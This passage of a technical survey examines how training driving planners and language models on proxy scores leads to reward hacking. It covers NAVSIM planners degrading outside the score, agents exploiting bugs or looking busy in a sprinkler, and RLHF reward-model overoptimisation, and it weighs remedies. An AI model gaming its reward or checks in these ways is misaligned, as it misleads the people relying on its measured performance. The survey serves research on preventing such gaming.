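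The simplest remedy is a wider buffer. If errors are normally distributed, searching 1,000 plans instead of one only raises the required buffer from 2.33σ to 4.26σ. But designers can rarely verify that a learned model's errors follow a normal distribution that far out. Errors beyond 4.26σ should occur about once in 100,000 plans, so a test set of a few thousand ordinary plans provides almost no evidence of how large they are.

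## Planners trained on a driving score

Developers use driving scores to train networks as well as to search for trajectories. These scores add or multiply the results of separate rules instead of strictly ranking the rules, but their thresholds work like tolerance bands. Several teams have measured how training on such a score changes driving.

### Rule violations as a training signal

Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, applied rulebook scores to the network that detects objects in a car's camera images. In their simulated car, a fixed controller sets the speed according to the detected objects, and four rules score the result:

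- collision, scored as the square of the car's speed on contact;
- clearance, scored as the number of metres by which the car falls short of a safe braking distance;
- unnecessary braking, scored as the deceleration when the road ahead is clear;
- progress, scored as the shortfall in acceleration when the road ahead is clear.

They left out the priorities and added the four scores, so one unit of squared speed counts as much as one metre of missing clearance.

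When a wrong detection leads to a violation, the program replaces it with the correct box and trains the network towards that box, weighting the correction by the total violation from that moment to the end of the run. This leaves little room for reward hacking, because the network always learns the true positions of objects, and a faulty score could only make it concentrate on the wrong ones.

Fan and colleagues trained one version of the network on detection accuracy, one on the rules, and one on a mixture of both, then tested all three on a new map. In clear weather, the total violation score was 105.6 with accuracy training and 76.5 with rule training. In fog, which was not in the training data for any version, rule training lowered the total from 479.3 to 129.4 and the collision score within it from 303.6 to 47.4.

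In clear weather, the mixture's total was 102.3, slightly better than with accuracy training, but its collision score was worse, at 45.7 instead of 42.8. The total does not prioritise collisions, and a ranking that did would have placed the mixture last of the three.

The new map and the fog test whether the training carries over to new conditions, but the results were scored with the same four rules used for training. Detection accuracy is a partly separate check. In clear weather, rule training raised accuracy from 54% to 84% for the objects that the rules count, which are those ahead of the car in its own lane, but lowered it from 66% to 58% for all other objects. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb belongs to the second group until they step into the lane. In the fog, rule training raised accuracy for both groups, so a gain for one did not always mean a loss for the other.

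### The NAVSIM score

Several recent planners train on the score of NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded traffic. As *NAVSIM* (2024) describes it, the planner sees one recorded moment and proposes a four-second trajectory. A simulated controller steers the car along this trajectory while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does. The PDM score (PDMS) then combines five results:

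| Part | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| NC | Collisions that are the car's fault | 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for a static object, otherwise 1 |
| DAC | Staying on the drivable area | 0 or 1 |
| EP | Progress, relative to a rule-based reference planner | 0 to 1 |
| TTC | Time to collision if the car kept its speed and heading | 0 if it ever falls below a threshold, otherwise 1 |
| C | Comfort | 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within fixed limits |

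Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. The formula is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12,

which is usually multiplied by 100.

The recorded human drivers score 94.8. They get full marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but make only 87.5% of the reference planner's progress, which accounts for the entire 5.2-point gap to a perfect score. A planner can therefore beat the human average only by driving farther in the four seconds than the human drivers did.

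*NAVSIM* compared the PDMS of 151 planners with their results in longer simulations with repeated replanning. PDMS predicted those results better than the usual measure, distance from the human trajectory. But only 12 of the planners used the score to choose their trajectories, so the correlation may not hold once planners optimise it. *NAVSIM* also warns that a high PDMS does not always mean good driving in these simulations.

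### Why multiplying is not ranking

A plan that hits a pedestrian scores zero, however fast and smooth it is, and any plan that passes both hard checks and earns some credit in the average scores higher. In this respect the hard checks act as a top tier, but the formula departs from lexicographic order in several ways.

All plans that get a zero on a hard check tie, so a collision at 10 km/h scores the same as one at 50 km/h. A lexicographic ranking would order them by severity. In a scene where every plan fails this way, the score gives the planner no guidance.

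The half mark for hitting a static object also lets lesser goals outweigh a collision. A plan that hits a traffic cone but gets full marks for everything else scores 50. Another plan avoids the cone but makes 60% of the reference progress and fails the time-to-collision check, so it scores only 41.7.

Training also lets a planner trade a higher risk of scoring zero for more progress, because it maximises the average score over many scenes. If a planner averages 90 points, an extra 1% risk of a zero lowers its average by 0.9 points. It can recover those points by raising its progress by about 2.2 percentage points. Giving strict priority to minimising the probability of a collision would rule out this trade.

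The tolerance bands are absolute thresholds within individual terms of the average. Any time to collision above the threshold gets full marks, as does any ride within the comfort limits.

### What the second version changed

NAVSIM's second version extends the formula. As *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives it, the extended score is

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TL × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 C + 2 EC) / 16.

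The new multipliers cover driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TL). The average now also includes lane keeping (LK) and extended comfort (EC), which compares the motion in consecutive plans. Even the new multipliers are not all pass-or-fail, since *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) lists a half mark for driving direction.

The new version also ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) defines this filter as setting the planner's result to 1 on any measure that the human trajectory fails. This prevents unfair penalties when, for example, the recorded map is wrong, but it also acts as a tolerance band with no upper limit. If the human driver briefly left the lane, a planner that leaves it for the whole four seconds still gets full marks for lane keeping. Scores from before and after a correction to this filter are not directly comparable,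 and *DriveFuture* (2026) reports them under separate names.

On its harder set of scenes, called navhard, the benchmark now tests a second plan as well. It has images prepared in advance for several positions that the car might have reached, and it scores a new plan from each. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), the weight of each position falls with the square of its distance *d* from the end of the first plan, as

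exp(−d² / 0.2 m²).

A position one metre from the endpoint gets less than 1% of the weight of one exactly at the endpoint. The benchmark multiplies the first plan's score by this weighted average. This tests only once whether a planner can continue from roughly where its first plan led.

### Gains on the score and losses outside it

Training a planner on the driving score raises that score. *ReCogDrive* (2025) first trained a planner to imitate human drivers, then used reinforcement learning, in which the planner tries out trajectories and learns from the reward for each. Reinforcement learning raised its PDMS by 2.8 points to 89.6. *FactorDrive* (2026) includes PDMS itself and closeness to the human trajectory in its reward.

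To find out what else had changed, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, compared published planners before and after such training. The table gives the changes in points, and jitter, the total variation in successive changes of heading, in radians:

| Planner | PDMS | EPDMS on the same plans | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | +4.2 | +1.9 | −1.3 | −5.8 | 0.50 to 1.69 |
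| ReCogDrive, large | +3.5 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.5 | 0.64 to 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | +2.6 | +1.9 | −0.1 | −1.2 | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | +2.9 | +0.3 | −1.3 | −2.0 | 0.62 to 1.99 |
| NoRD | +10.8 | +9.7 | +1.7 | +1.4 | 0.99 to 0.78 |

The statistical tests did not support Qwen-Drive's change in direction or DiffusionDrive's gain in EPDMS. DiffusionDrive's figures also come from two different released versions, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the difference.

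PDMS gives no weight to driving direction. To confirm this, Zhu and colleagues shifted 42 plans sideways into oncoming lanes while keeping the scored properties nearly equal. The shifted plans went the wrong way for an average of 8.8 metres, and the average score changed by 0.002 points.

This proves that the score omits direction compliance, but not that the trained planners gained points by exploiting the omission. Direction compliance may have fallen as a side effect of some other change. The evidence of exploitation is stronger for TOAD, which searches for trajectories with a higher predicted PDMS while the car drives, without changing the trained planner. The candidates with the highest predicted PDMS did score higher on actual PDMS, but their direction compliance and EPDMS fell. When the search used the second version's score, which includes direction, compliance rose slightly. TOAD's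 normal selection rule also penalises uncomfortable trajectories and those far from the starting plan. Later in the search, this rule chose trajectories with better direction compliance than the top-scoring candidates had.

NoRD is the main counterexample. It was trained on PDMS but also improved on driving direction and lane keeping, which its reward did not include. Zhu and colleagues point out that it started from a much lower score, so it had more room to improve. It also chooses from a fixed set of trajectories derived from human driving, which may have prevented the strange plans that a less constrained planner can produce.

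### Inside the comfort limits

The planners did not end up near the edge of the comfort band, where a planner that exploits the band should be. Across all the planners and scenes that Zhu and colleagues evaluated, the planners failed on comfort in only 0.14% of cases. On the hard scenes, both versions of DiffusionDrive used, on average, about a third of whichever comfort limit they came closest to, as did human drivers.

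This is partly because the benchmark measures comfort after a simulated controller has followed the plan. In the small ReCogDrive, reinforcement learning raised the planned peak acceleration from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the car's actual peak along the road rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Large changes in the plan can therefore have little effect on the score. When Zhu and colleagues smoothed the positions in DiffusionDrive's plans, they removed 70 to 74% of the jitter, but the average score changed by less than one point.

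They also replaced the comfort threshold with three continuous scores. DiffusionDrive's newer version kept its lead under all three, so its gain did not depend on the threshold. A continuous comfort score still has the blind spot if it measures the motion after the controller has smoothed it.

Plan-R1, another planner, is a small example of movement inside a band. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on a modified version of the score from nuPlan, a simulator that replays recorded traffic or lets other cars react. The ride became slightly rougher, mostly within the limits, while the driving improved on several measures that matter more. Its score rose by 3.4 points with replayed traffic and by 6.7 with reactive traffic, and it stayed on the road more often in both. Its average peak jerk also rose, by 0.07 and 0.15 m/s³ respectively, and the share of comfortable runs fell by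 0.9 points with reactive traffic but showed no reliable change with replayed traffic.

### When the planner has to drive on

To test repeated replanning, Zhu and colleagues ran planners through 288 difficult scenes in another simulator, WorldEngine. The planner received new images and made a new plan every half second for four seconds. In one setting, a simulated controller followed each plan, as in NAVSIM. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly as planned. Other road users repeated their recorded movements in both. The table gives PDMS before and after optimisation:

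| Planner | With a controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | 58.0 to 79.8 | 68.8 to 45.2 |
| ReCogDrive, large | 62.8 to 78.6 | 69.0 to 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 to 83.4 | 78.7 to 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 to 64.8 | 51.6 to 67.2 |
| TOAD (search only) | 84.3 to 91.6 | 76.1 to 85.4 |

After training, all five planners improved with a controller, but three became much worse with playback. Qwen-Drive left the road in 111 scenes with playback, up from 26 before training, while its departures with a controller fell from 66 to 27.

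A real car always has a controller, so the gains in the middle column are more relevant. They are also good evidence that the improvement is not purely cosmetic, because the planner had to handle situations its own earlier plans had created. But the gains of three planners depended on how the car carried out their plans, and a real car's controller will differ from the simulated one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the controller may suppress variations in the plans whose effects appear under playback, though they have not isolated this as the cause.

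The failure depended on replanning. When Qwen-Drive kept its first plan for the whole run, switching from a controller to playback changed its score by only half a point. In an earlier set of playback runs with replanning, the trained planner predicted that the car would slow down in 82.6% of its plans, but each new plan set a speed averaging 2.18 m/s higher than the previous plan had predicted for the same moment. All seven revisions raised the speed in 196 of 287 scenes, compared with one scene for the version before reinforcement learning.

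Each plan may look cautious by itself, yet the car does not slow down as predicted because the next plan cancels the slowdown. A score that rates each plan separately does not account for this. Slack that a planner renews at every decision causes a similar problem.

### Simple and complex driving rewards

A designer can instead reward whole drives in a simulator where other cars react. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, compared two such rewards in CARLA, a simulator with artificial towns. The older reward comes from a planner called Roach and adds separate terms for the right speed, position and heading. Theirs pays only for progress along the route:

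reward = share of the route completed in this step × penalties − T.

The whole route is worth 100 points. Each penalty is a factor below 1 for an offence such as speeding. A collision ends the drive, so the car earns nothing more. T also subtracts one point for a collision or for running a red light.

This again resembles a priority order but isn't one, because the number of points lost in a crash depends on how much of the route is left. Before discounting, a planner loses 51 points for a crash halfway along the route and two for a crash with 1% of the route to go.

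Jaeger and colleagues found reward hacking in planners trained with Roach's reward. A car standing still at a red light earns the full reward for correct speed, so some planners learned to wait through the green light and collect the same reward during the next red. This behaviour eventually disappeared in many training runs, but the final planner still approached green lights unusually slowly. Jaeger and colleagues presume that it slowed down to catch the next red light. Their own reward avoids the loophole because a car can earn the reward for each part of the route only once.

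The simpler reward was not better under all conditions. The table gives CARLA's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, for two batch sizes (the number of samples behind each training step):

| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With the larger batch, the planner trained on Roach's reward barely drove on many routes, because standing still earned high rewards for position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesise that larger batches smooth the training signal and make it easier to get stuck in such a solution.

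Larger batches made it possible to train CaRL on 300 million samples, 30 times as many as in earlier work. Its driving score reached 64, compared with 22 for Roach, and its rate of collisions with vehicles was 0.36, compared with 2.42. The extra data and different training settings also contributed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. In nuPlan, CaRL's overall score was 91.3 when other cars did not react and 90.6 when they did, while a leading imitation planner's score fell from 89.6 to 82.7. CaRL also had the better collision score in reactive traffic, at 97.1 compared with 93.1.

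These results count against the view that training on a score mainly teaches a planner to exploit it. Collisions were part of CaRL's reward, but the simulator counted actual contacts between moving cars over whole drives. CaRL received the true positions of all road users, so the tests left out perception errors. A rule-based planner still did slightly better on nuPlan, scoring 92.1 overall in reactive traffic. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that they set wide comfort limits in CARLA, so a ride within those limits might not be comfortable in a real car.

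### Targets for the hard checks

Training on a multiplied score can also fail to raise the score itself. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, started from a planner that imitated human drivers and trained it in several ways. Their algorithm samples a group of trajectories for each scene and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They tested the results on NAVSIM's hard scenes. The first three columns are for recorded scenes:

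| Training | No collision | On the road | Progress | EPDMS, recorded scenes | EPDMS, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 95.3 | 78.9 | 83.6 | 65.1 | 44.4 |
| EPDMS as the reward | 89.7 | 80.0 | 94.4 | 61.2 | 38.1 |
| Equal-weight sum | 90.8 | 66.1 | 95.4 | 49.0 | 37.0 |
| Target of 99% for each check | 95.7 | 92.8 | 79.6 | 77.4 | 51.6 |

Training on EPDMS raised progress by almost 11 points but lowered the collision score by more than five, so EPDMS fell. A planner trained on the same reward with a second algorithm also scored below the starting planner. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the way EPDMS multiplies the rest of the score by its hard checks. If every trajectory in a group fails a hard check, all of them score zero, and the planner cannot learn which was closest to passing. They did not test this explanation separately, and it does not apply to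 every planner, since ReCogDrive and NoRD raised their PDMS by training on PDMS.

The most successful method in the table treats the checks on collisions, drivable area and driving direction as constraints. Each has a target of 99%, which amounts to a tolerance of 1% on the failure rate. As in LexiSafe, each also has a weight that adjusts during training.

The tolerance did not hold in the test. On recorded scenes, the planner failed the collision check 4.3% of the time and left the road 7.2% of the time. On synthetic scenes, the rates were 14.7% and 17.0%. Training adjusts the weights according to failures in the training scenes, so a limit on the average failure rate in those scenes does not carry over to others. The test scenes were also harder by design.

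None of these studies trains a planner on a lexicographic ranking with tolerance bands and then measures its actual violations with a test outside the reward. Girgis and colleagues set tolerances but did not rank the three checks. Li and Czarnecki used both a ranking and tolerances for their simulated cars, but the collisions they counted were part of the reward. Testing whether the bands hold under optimisation would require training the same planner with several band widths and counting its violations on full drives, using an evaluator not used in training.

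## What happens when a proxy is pushed past its valid range

A driving score can rank ordinary plans well and still lead a strong optimiser to bad plans. Researchers have measured this most directly outside driving benchmarks, in control simulators and language models, where they could track both the proxy and the true objective as optimisation became stronger. Their results also help show which failures a tolerance band can prevent.

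### A strict definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if they put any two policies in opposite orders. (Skalse also led the separate work on lexicographic learning agents described earlier.) Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected totals that policy π earns under the two rewards. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

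J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it misses some value but never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Ignoring small differences in value can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, a proxy that gives 1 point for each ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen (truly worth 3).

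The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a region where any small enough change to a policy's action probabilities gives another policy in the region. Two rewards are unhackable on such a set only if they rank all its policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward has straight, parallel contours in the space of these frequencies. If two rewards' contours run in different directions, some small change of policy raises one total and lowers the other.

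The theorem also covers the set of policies whose total is within ε of the best, for any positive ε, so relative slack on a whole-run proxy does not rule out hacking. The proxy ranks at least two of the surviving policies in the wrong order unless it ranks them all exactly as the true reward does.

Skalse and co-authors prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this result, which fails if the policies' frequencies all lie on one line, because every reward then ranks the policies in one order or its reverse. The result also guarantees only that such a proxy exists, not that designers have found it.

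The 2026 paper extends the impossibility theorem to planners that use a learned model of the world. Even with a perfect reward, errors in the model can put two policies in the wrong order, and on large policy sets this is essentially unavoidable. Restricting the planner to a finite set of policies does not always prevent this. The paper therefore relaxes the requirement that policies be ordered correctly by adding a tolerance ε, and derives a planning horizon within which a model is certain to meet the relaxed requirement. Skalse and colleagues had suggested a similar relaxation for rewards, in which a wrong order counts only if the true values differ by more than ε.

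### From one reward to an ordered list

The theorem covers single rewards, so extending it to ordered rewards is an inference. Under strict priority, if two policies have different totals on the top proxy, that proxy alone decides their order. If it misorders them, the full ranking does too. The second reward can vary slightly more without changing the ranking, because it is only used to compare policies that tie on the first. For example, if safety ranks first and comfort second, adding a multiple of the safety reward to the comfort reward changes none of these comparisons.

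An absolute threshold changes more. It replaces the expected total J with min(J, τ), which turns some preferences into ties but never reverses one. If J is the true total, the capped ranking differs from the original but is still unhackable. The theorem rules out this combination for a single reward.

This works only if the cap applies to the expected total. Skalse and colleagues compare a bell-shaped true reward with a step function that looks like a simplified version of it. Suppose positions A, B and C have true rewards of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1, while the step function gives them 1, 1 and 0. Going to A or C with equal probability has an average true reward of 0.55, which is better than the 0.4 for staying at B. Under the step function, it averages 0.5, which is worse than the 1 for staying. A rule margin can cause the same reversal, because it cuts off the violation at each moment before the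 planner adds the violations up.

If J is only a proxy, a policy that reaches τ is treated as tied with all the others that do, even if its true total is poor. The planner then uses the next rule to choose among the tied policies.

### Stronger controllers in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed proxies in four simulators. They trained policy networks of different sizes on each proxy, with parameter counts that spanned two to four orders of magnitude. Four cases show the range of results:

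| Simulator | Proxy | True objective | Behaviour of larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway merge | Average speed | Short commutes, little acceleration | Stopped the cars they controlled on the slip road |
| Pandemic | Public health and the economy | The same, plus political cost | Imposed restrictions earlier |
| Blood glucose | Health risk | Cost of treatment | Gave more insulin |
| River Raid, a video game | Surviving with little shooting | Game score | Survived longer and scored more |

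In the first case, small networks let their cars merge, which slowed traffic on the main road a little. Larger networks kept their cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the main road carried far more cars than the slip road, but the passengers on the slip road never arrived.

The true objective fell as networks grew for five of the nine proxies, and for four of these it fell abruptly at a particular size. It also fell when Pan and his co-authors let the traffic controller choose its acceleration more finely, while the proxy stayed about the same. In one version of River Raid, longer training first raised the true objective and then lowered it.

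Four proxies did not lead to hacking as network size increased, so a flawed proxy does not always cause it. Correlation with the true objective partly predicted which proxies would fail. Very closely correlated proxies did not lead to hacking, and negatively correlated ones led to the most, but hacking also occurred with some proxies that were clearly positively correlated.

Pan and colleagues also tested detectors for such behaviour, which compared an unknown policy's action probabilities with those of a trusted policy, a smaller network known to behave acceptably. A detector's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. One detector scored 88.9% on a traffic bottleneck task but 45.2% on the pandemic task. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

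### Keeping close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the strict definition impractical because it accepts almost nothing but rescaled copies of the true reward. Their own definition compares the optimised policy with a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward (correlation *r*) only over the states and actions that the base policy visits, so it can be completely wrong elsewhere. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that its repaired proxies are not hackable in this sense.

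The remedy is to maximise the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. The usual penalty in language-model training compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. The difference matters in long tasks, where small departures add up, as slack allowed on each action does. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

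Their experiments reused three of Pan's tasks, sometimes with different objectives. For glucose they reversed the roles, so the true reward was now the patient's health and the proxy favoured cheap treatment. They added a language model and a small garden in which a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
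|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same penalty | not trained |

Every policy did worse than its base policy when trained without a penalty, and better when trained with the penalty on states and actions. This penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. These results use the best penalty strength for each task, which a designer could not identify without measuring the true reward. The "true" reward for the language model was a larger reward model, which Laidlaw's team did not use for training because they found that enough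 optimisation could exploit it too.

They also prove a lower limit on the improvement in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Gains in the proxy and true rewards are each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The divergence χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy, and is zero if the two are the same. If the proxy gain is 0.5 and the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is 0.8, the true reward is certain to improve as long as χ² is below 0.69. With a correlation of 0.5, that limit falls to 0.33. The guarantee does not apply if the new policy goes anywhere that the base policy never goes.

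*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* criticises this method for offering only weak protection against the worst case. Its method trains the policy against the least favourable reward that has correlation *r* with the proxy, and it reports better worst-case results in all its environments. But its lower bound on the true gain reaches zero at the same χ² as the formula above. The newer method reduces the possible damage, but it does not let a designer move farther from the base policy and still be sure of an improvement.

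### Holding language-model rewards at a threshold

Another approach limits how far training raises the proxy. Developers often train a language model on several reward models, each scoring one aspect of its text. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) look for each reward's "proxy point", the level beyond which the text gets worse, and train the model not to exceed it.

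They tested this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which had to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how well the wording of a reply matched a human reply. The other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. To find the proxy points, the team:

1. trained the model on each reward separately, five times each, with no penalty for departing from the original model;
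2. recorded both rewards and a separate evaluation score throughout training;
3. fitted a smooth surface to the evaluation score as a function of the two rewards, ignoring regions with little data;
4. took the highest point on that surface, which was 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

This joint peak differed from the two peaks found separately, and using it as the threshold gave better results. Because the rewards influence each other, a designer cannot safely set each reward's threshold independently.

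The method requires repeated measurements of the true objective, which designers usually lack. Moskovitz and his co-authors used an average of six automatic measures as a substitute, three of overlap with the human reply and three of length and variety. They chose these so that the evaluation score would fall when the model overoptimised either reward, not to represent human preferences. The experiment therefore shows that training can stop near a known peak, but not that people would prefer the resulting text.

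The team compared three ways of using the thresholds:

| Version | Main goal | Condition on each reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Stay close to the original model | At least the threshold | Better than ordinary training |
| Target | Stay close to the original model | Exactly the threshold | Slightly better than the floor by the end |
| Ceiling | Maximise both rewards | At most the threshold | Worse than the other two, and less stable |

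Each reward has a weight that adjusts during training. In the floor version, the weight falls towards zero once the reward passes its threshold. In the target version, it can become negative and push the reward back down. As a result, the intent reward kept rising past its threshold in the floor version, which Moskovitz and colleagues suggest may explain that version's slightly lower final score. They had warned that a reward with no weight can still rise as the model improves on another.

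Raising or lowering the thresholds by 10% gave worse results. When the team trained three times longer than planned, the target version was more stable than ordinary training with fixed weights. They also found thresholds during a single run by trying a pair, measuring the evaluation score and moving towards better pairs. This saved computation but still required the evaluation score. They caution that few pairs were achievable in this task, so the search may have started near a good one.

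### Later work on constrained language models

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implemented the method as a baseline, with one learned reward model. It located the proxy point by plotting a "gold" model's evaluation against the reward. Doing so again assumes a better evaluator than the reward used for training.

Other follow-ups address the mathematics of the constraints. Moskovitz's team could rely on a guarantee only for the average over training, while the weights and rewards of any particular version could swing widely. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) aims to guarantee the final version instead. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjusting weight with a fixed penalty on

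max(0, expected cost above the limit),

and shows that the best policy under this penalty exceeds the limit by at most a small amount. The limit still applies to the average response. A limit on every response, the paper argues, would make training brittle.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) shows a model using up its tolerance band. The method trains a model to be helpful while keeping a harm score below a threshold. Once the score fell below the threshold, training put less weight on harm. Loosening the threshold made responses more helpful but also more harmful. Training traded safety for helpfulness within the threshold, as a planner trades safety for comfort within its band. A learned model scored the harm, so the result does not show whether responses with acceptable scores were actually harmless.

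### Overshooting a threshold and meeting it falsely

Capping a reward assumes that the reward is accurate up to the cap. This was roughly true in the conversation experiment, because the evaluation score rose with each reward at first and fell only later. A cap removes the incentive to exceed it but leaves the incentive to reach it by raising the proxy without doing the task.

The tomato garden shows the difference. The proxy counts tomatoes that appear watered, and a robot standing in the sprinkler sees all of them as watered. The numbers below are invented for illustration:

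| Behaviour | Tomatoes that appear watered | Tomatoes watered | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering by hand | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Standing in the sprinkler | 12 | 0 | 1 |

Standing in the sprinkler scores 12 on the proxy and watering the tomatoes scores 8, so without a cap the robot stands in the sprinkler. With a cap at 8, the two behaviours tie and the next priority decides between them. If that priority is to save effort, the robot still stands in the sprinkler. Lowering the cap to 4 changes nothing, because the behaviours still tie. If the next priority is instead to act like a trusted gardener, the robot waters the tomatoes.

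A cap can even make cheating more attractive. Suppose the sprinkler is broken, and wetting only the leaves makes 7 tomatoes appear watered for an effort of 3. An uncapped robot waters by hand, because that makes 8 appear watered. With a cap at 7, the two methods tie, so the robot moves to its lower priority of saving effort and wets the leaves.

None of the experiments tested this directly, but some of the reported behaviour fits it. In River Raid, some of Pan's agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game continued. The stationary plane earned a high reward for surviving without shooting. A cap on survival time would not have removed this behaviour, because the plane could stay still until it reached the cap. Similarly, in NAVSIM, jagged plans passed the comfort check after a simulated controller had smoothed them.

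The motorway case is less clear. If ordinary merging could reach the cap on average speed, blocking the slip road would earn nothing extra. But a stationary car doesn't accelerate, so a second priority on gentle acceleration could still favour blocking the slip road. And if traffic were too heavy for ordinary merging to reach the cap, blocking might be the only way to reach it. The right cap therefore depends on the conditions, as does the right level for a fixed safety threshold in a difficult traffic scene.

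The success of the floor and target versions may depend on their main goal as much as on their thresholds. Once both rewards reached their thresholds, the remaining goal was to stay close to the original model, which had learned from human text. This goal discourages strange ways of reaching a threshold. Moskovitz's results fit this explanation, because lower thresholds let the model start moving back towards the original sooner. The ceiling version, which kept maximising the rewards themselves, did worse, but its training was also unstable, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the goal.

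A driving planner usually ranks comfort or progress just below safety, and neither favours familiar behaviour. Designers could instead put closeness to a trusted driver's behaviour in that position, so that the planner picks the closest plan within the safety band. Laidlaw's results imply that they should measure closeness over the situations the car reaches, not only over its individual actions. This ranking would still offer little protection in situations the trusted driver never met, and would discourage plans safer than that driver's.
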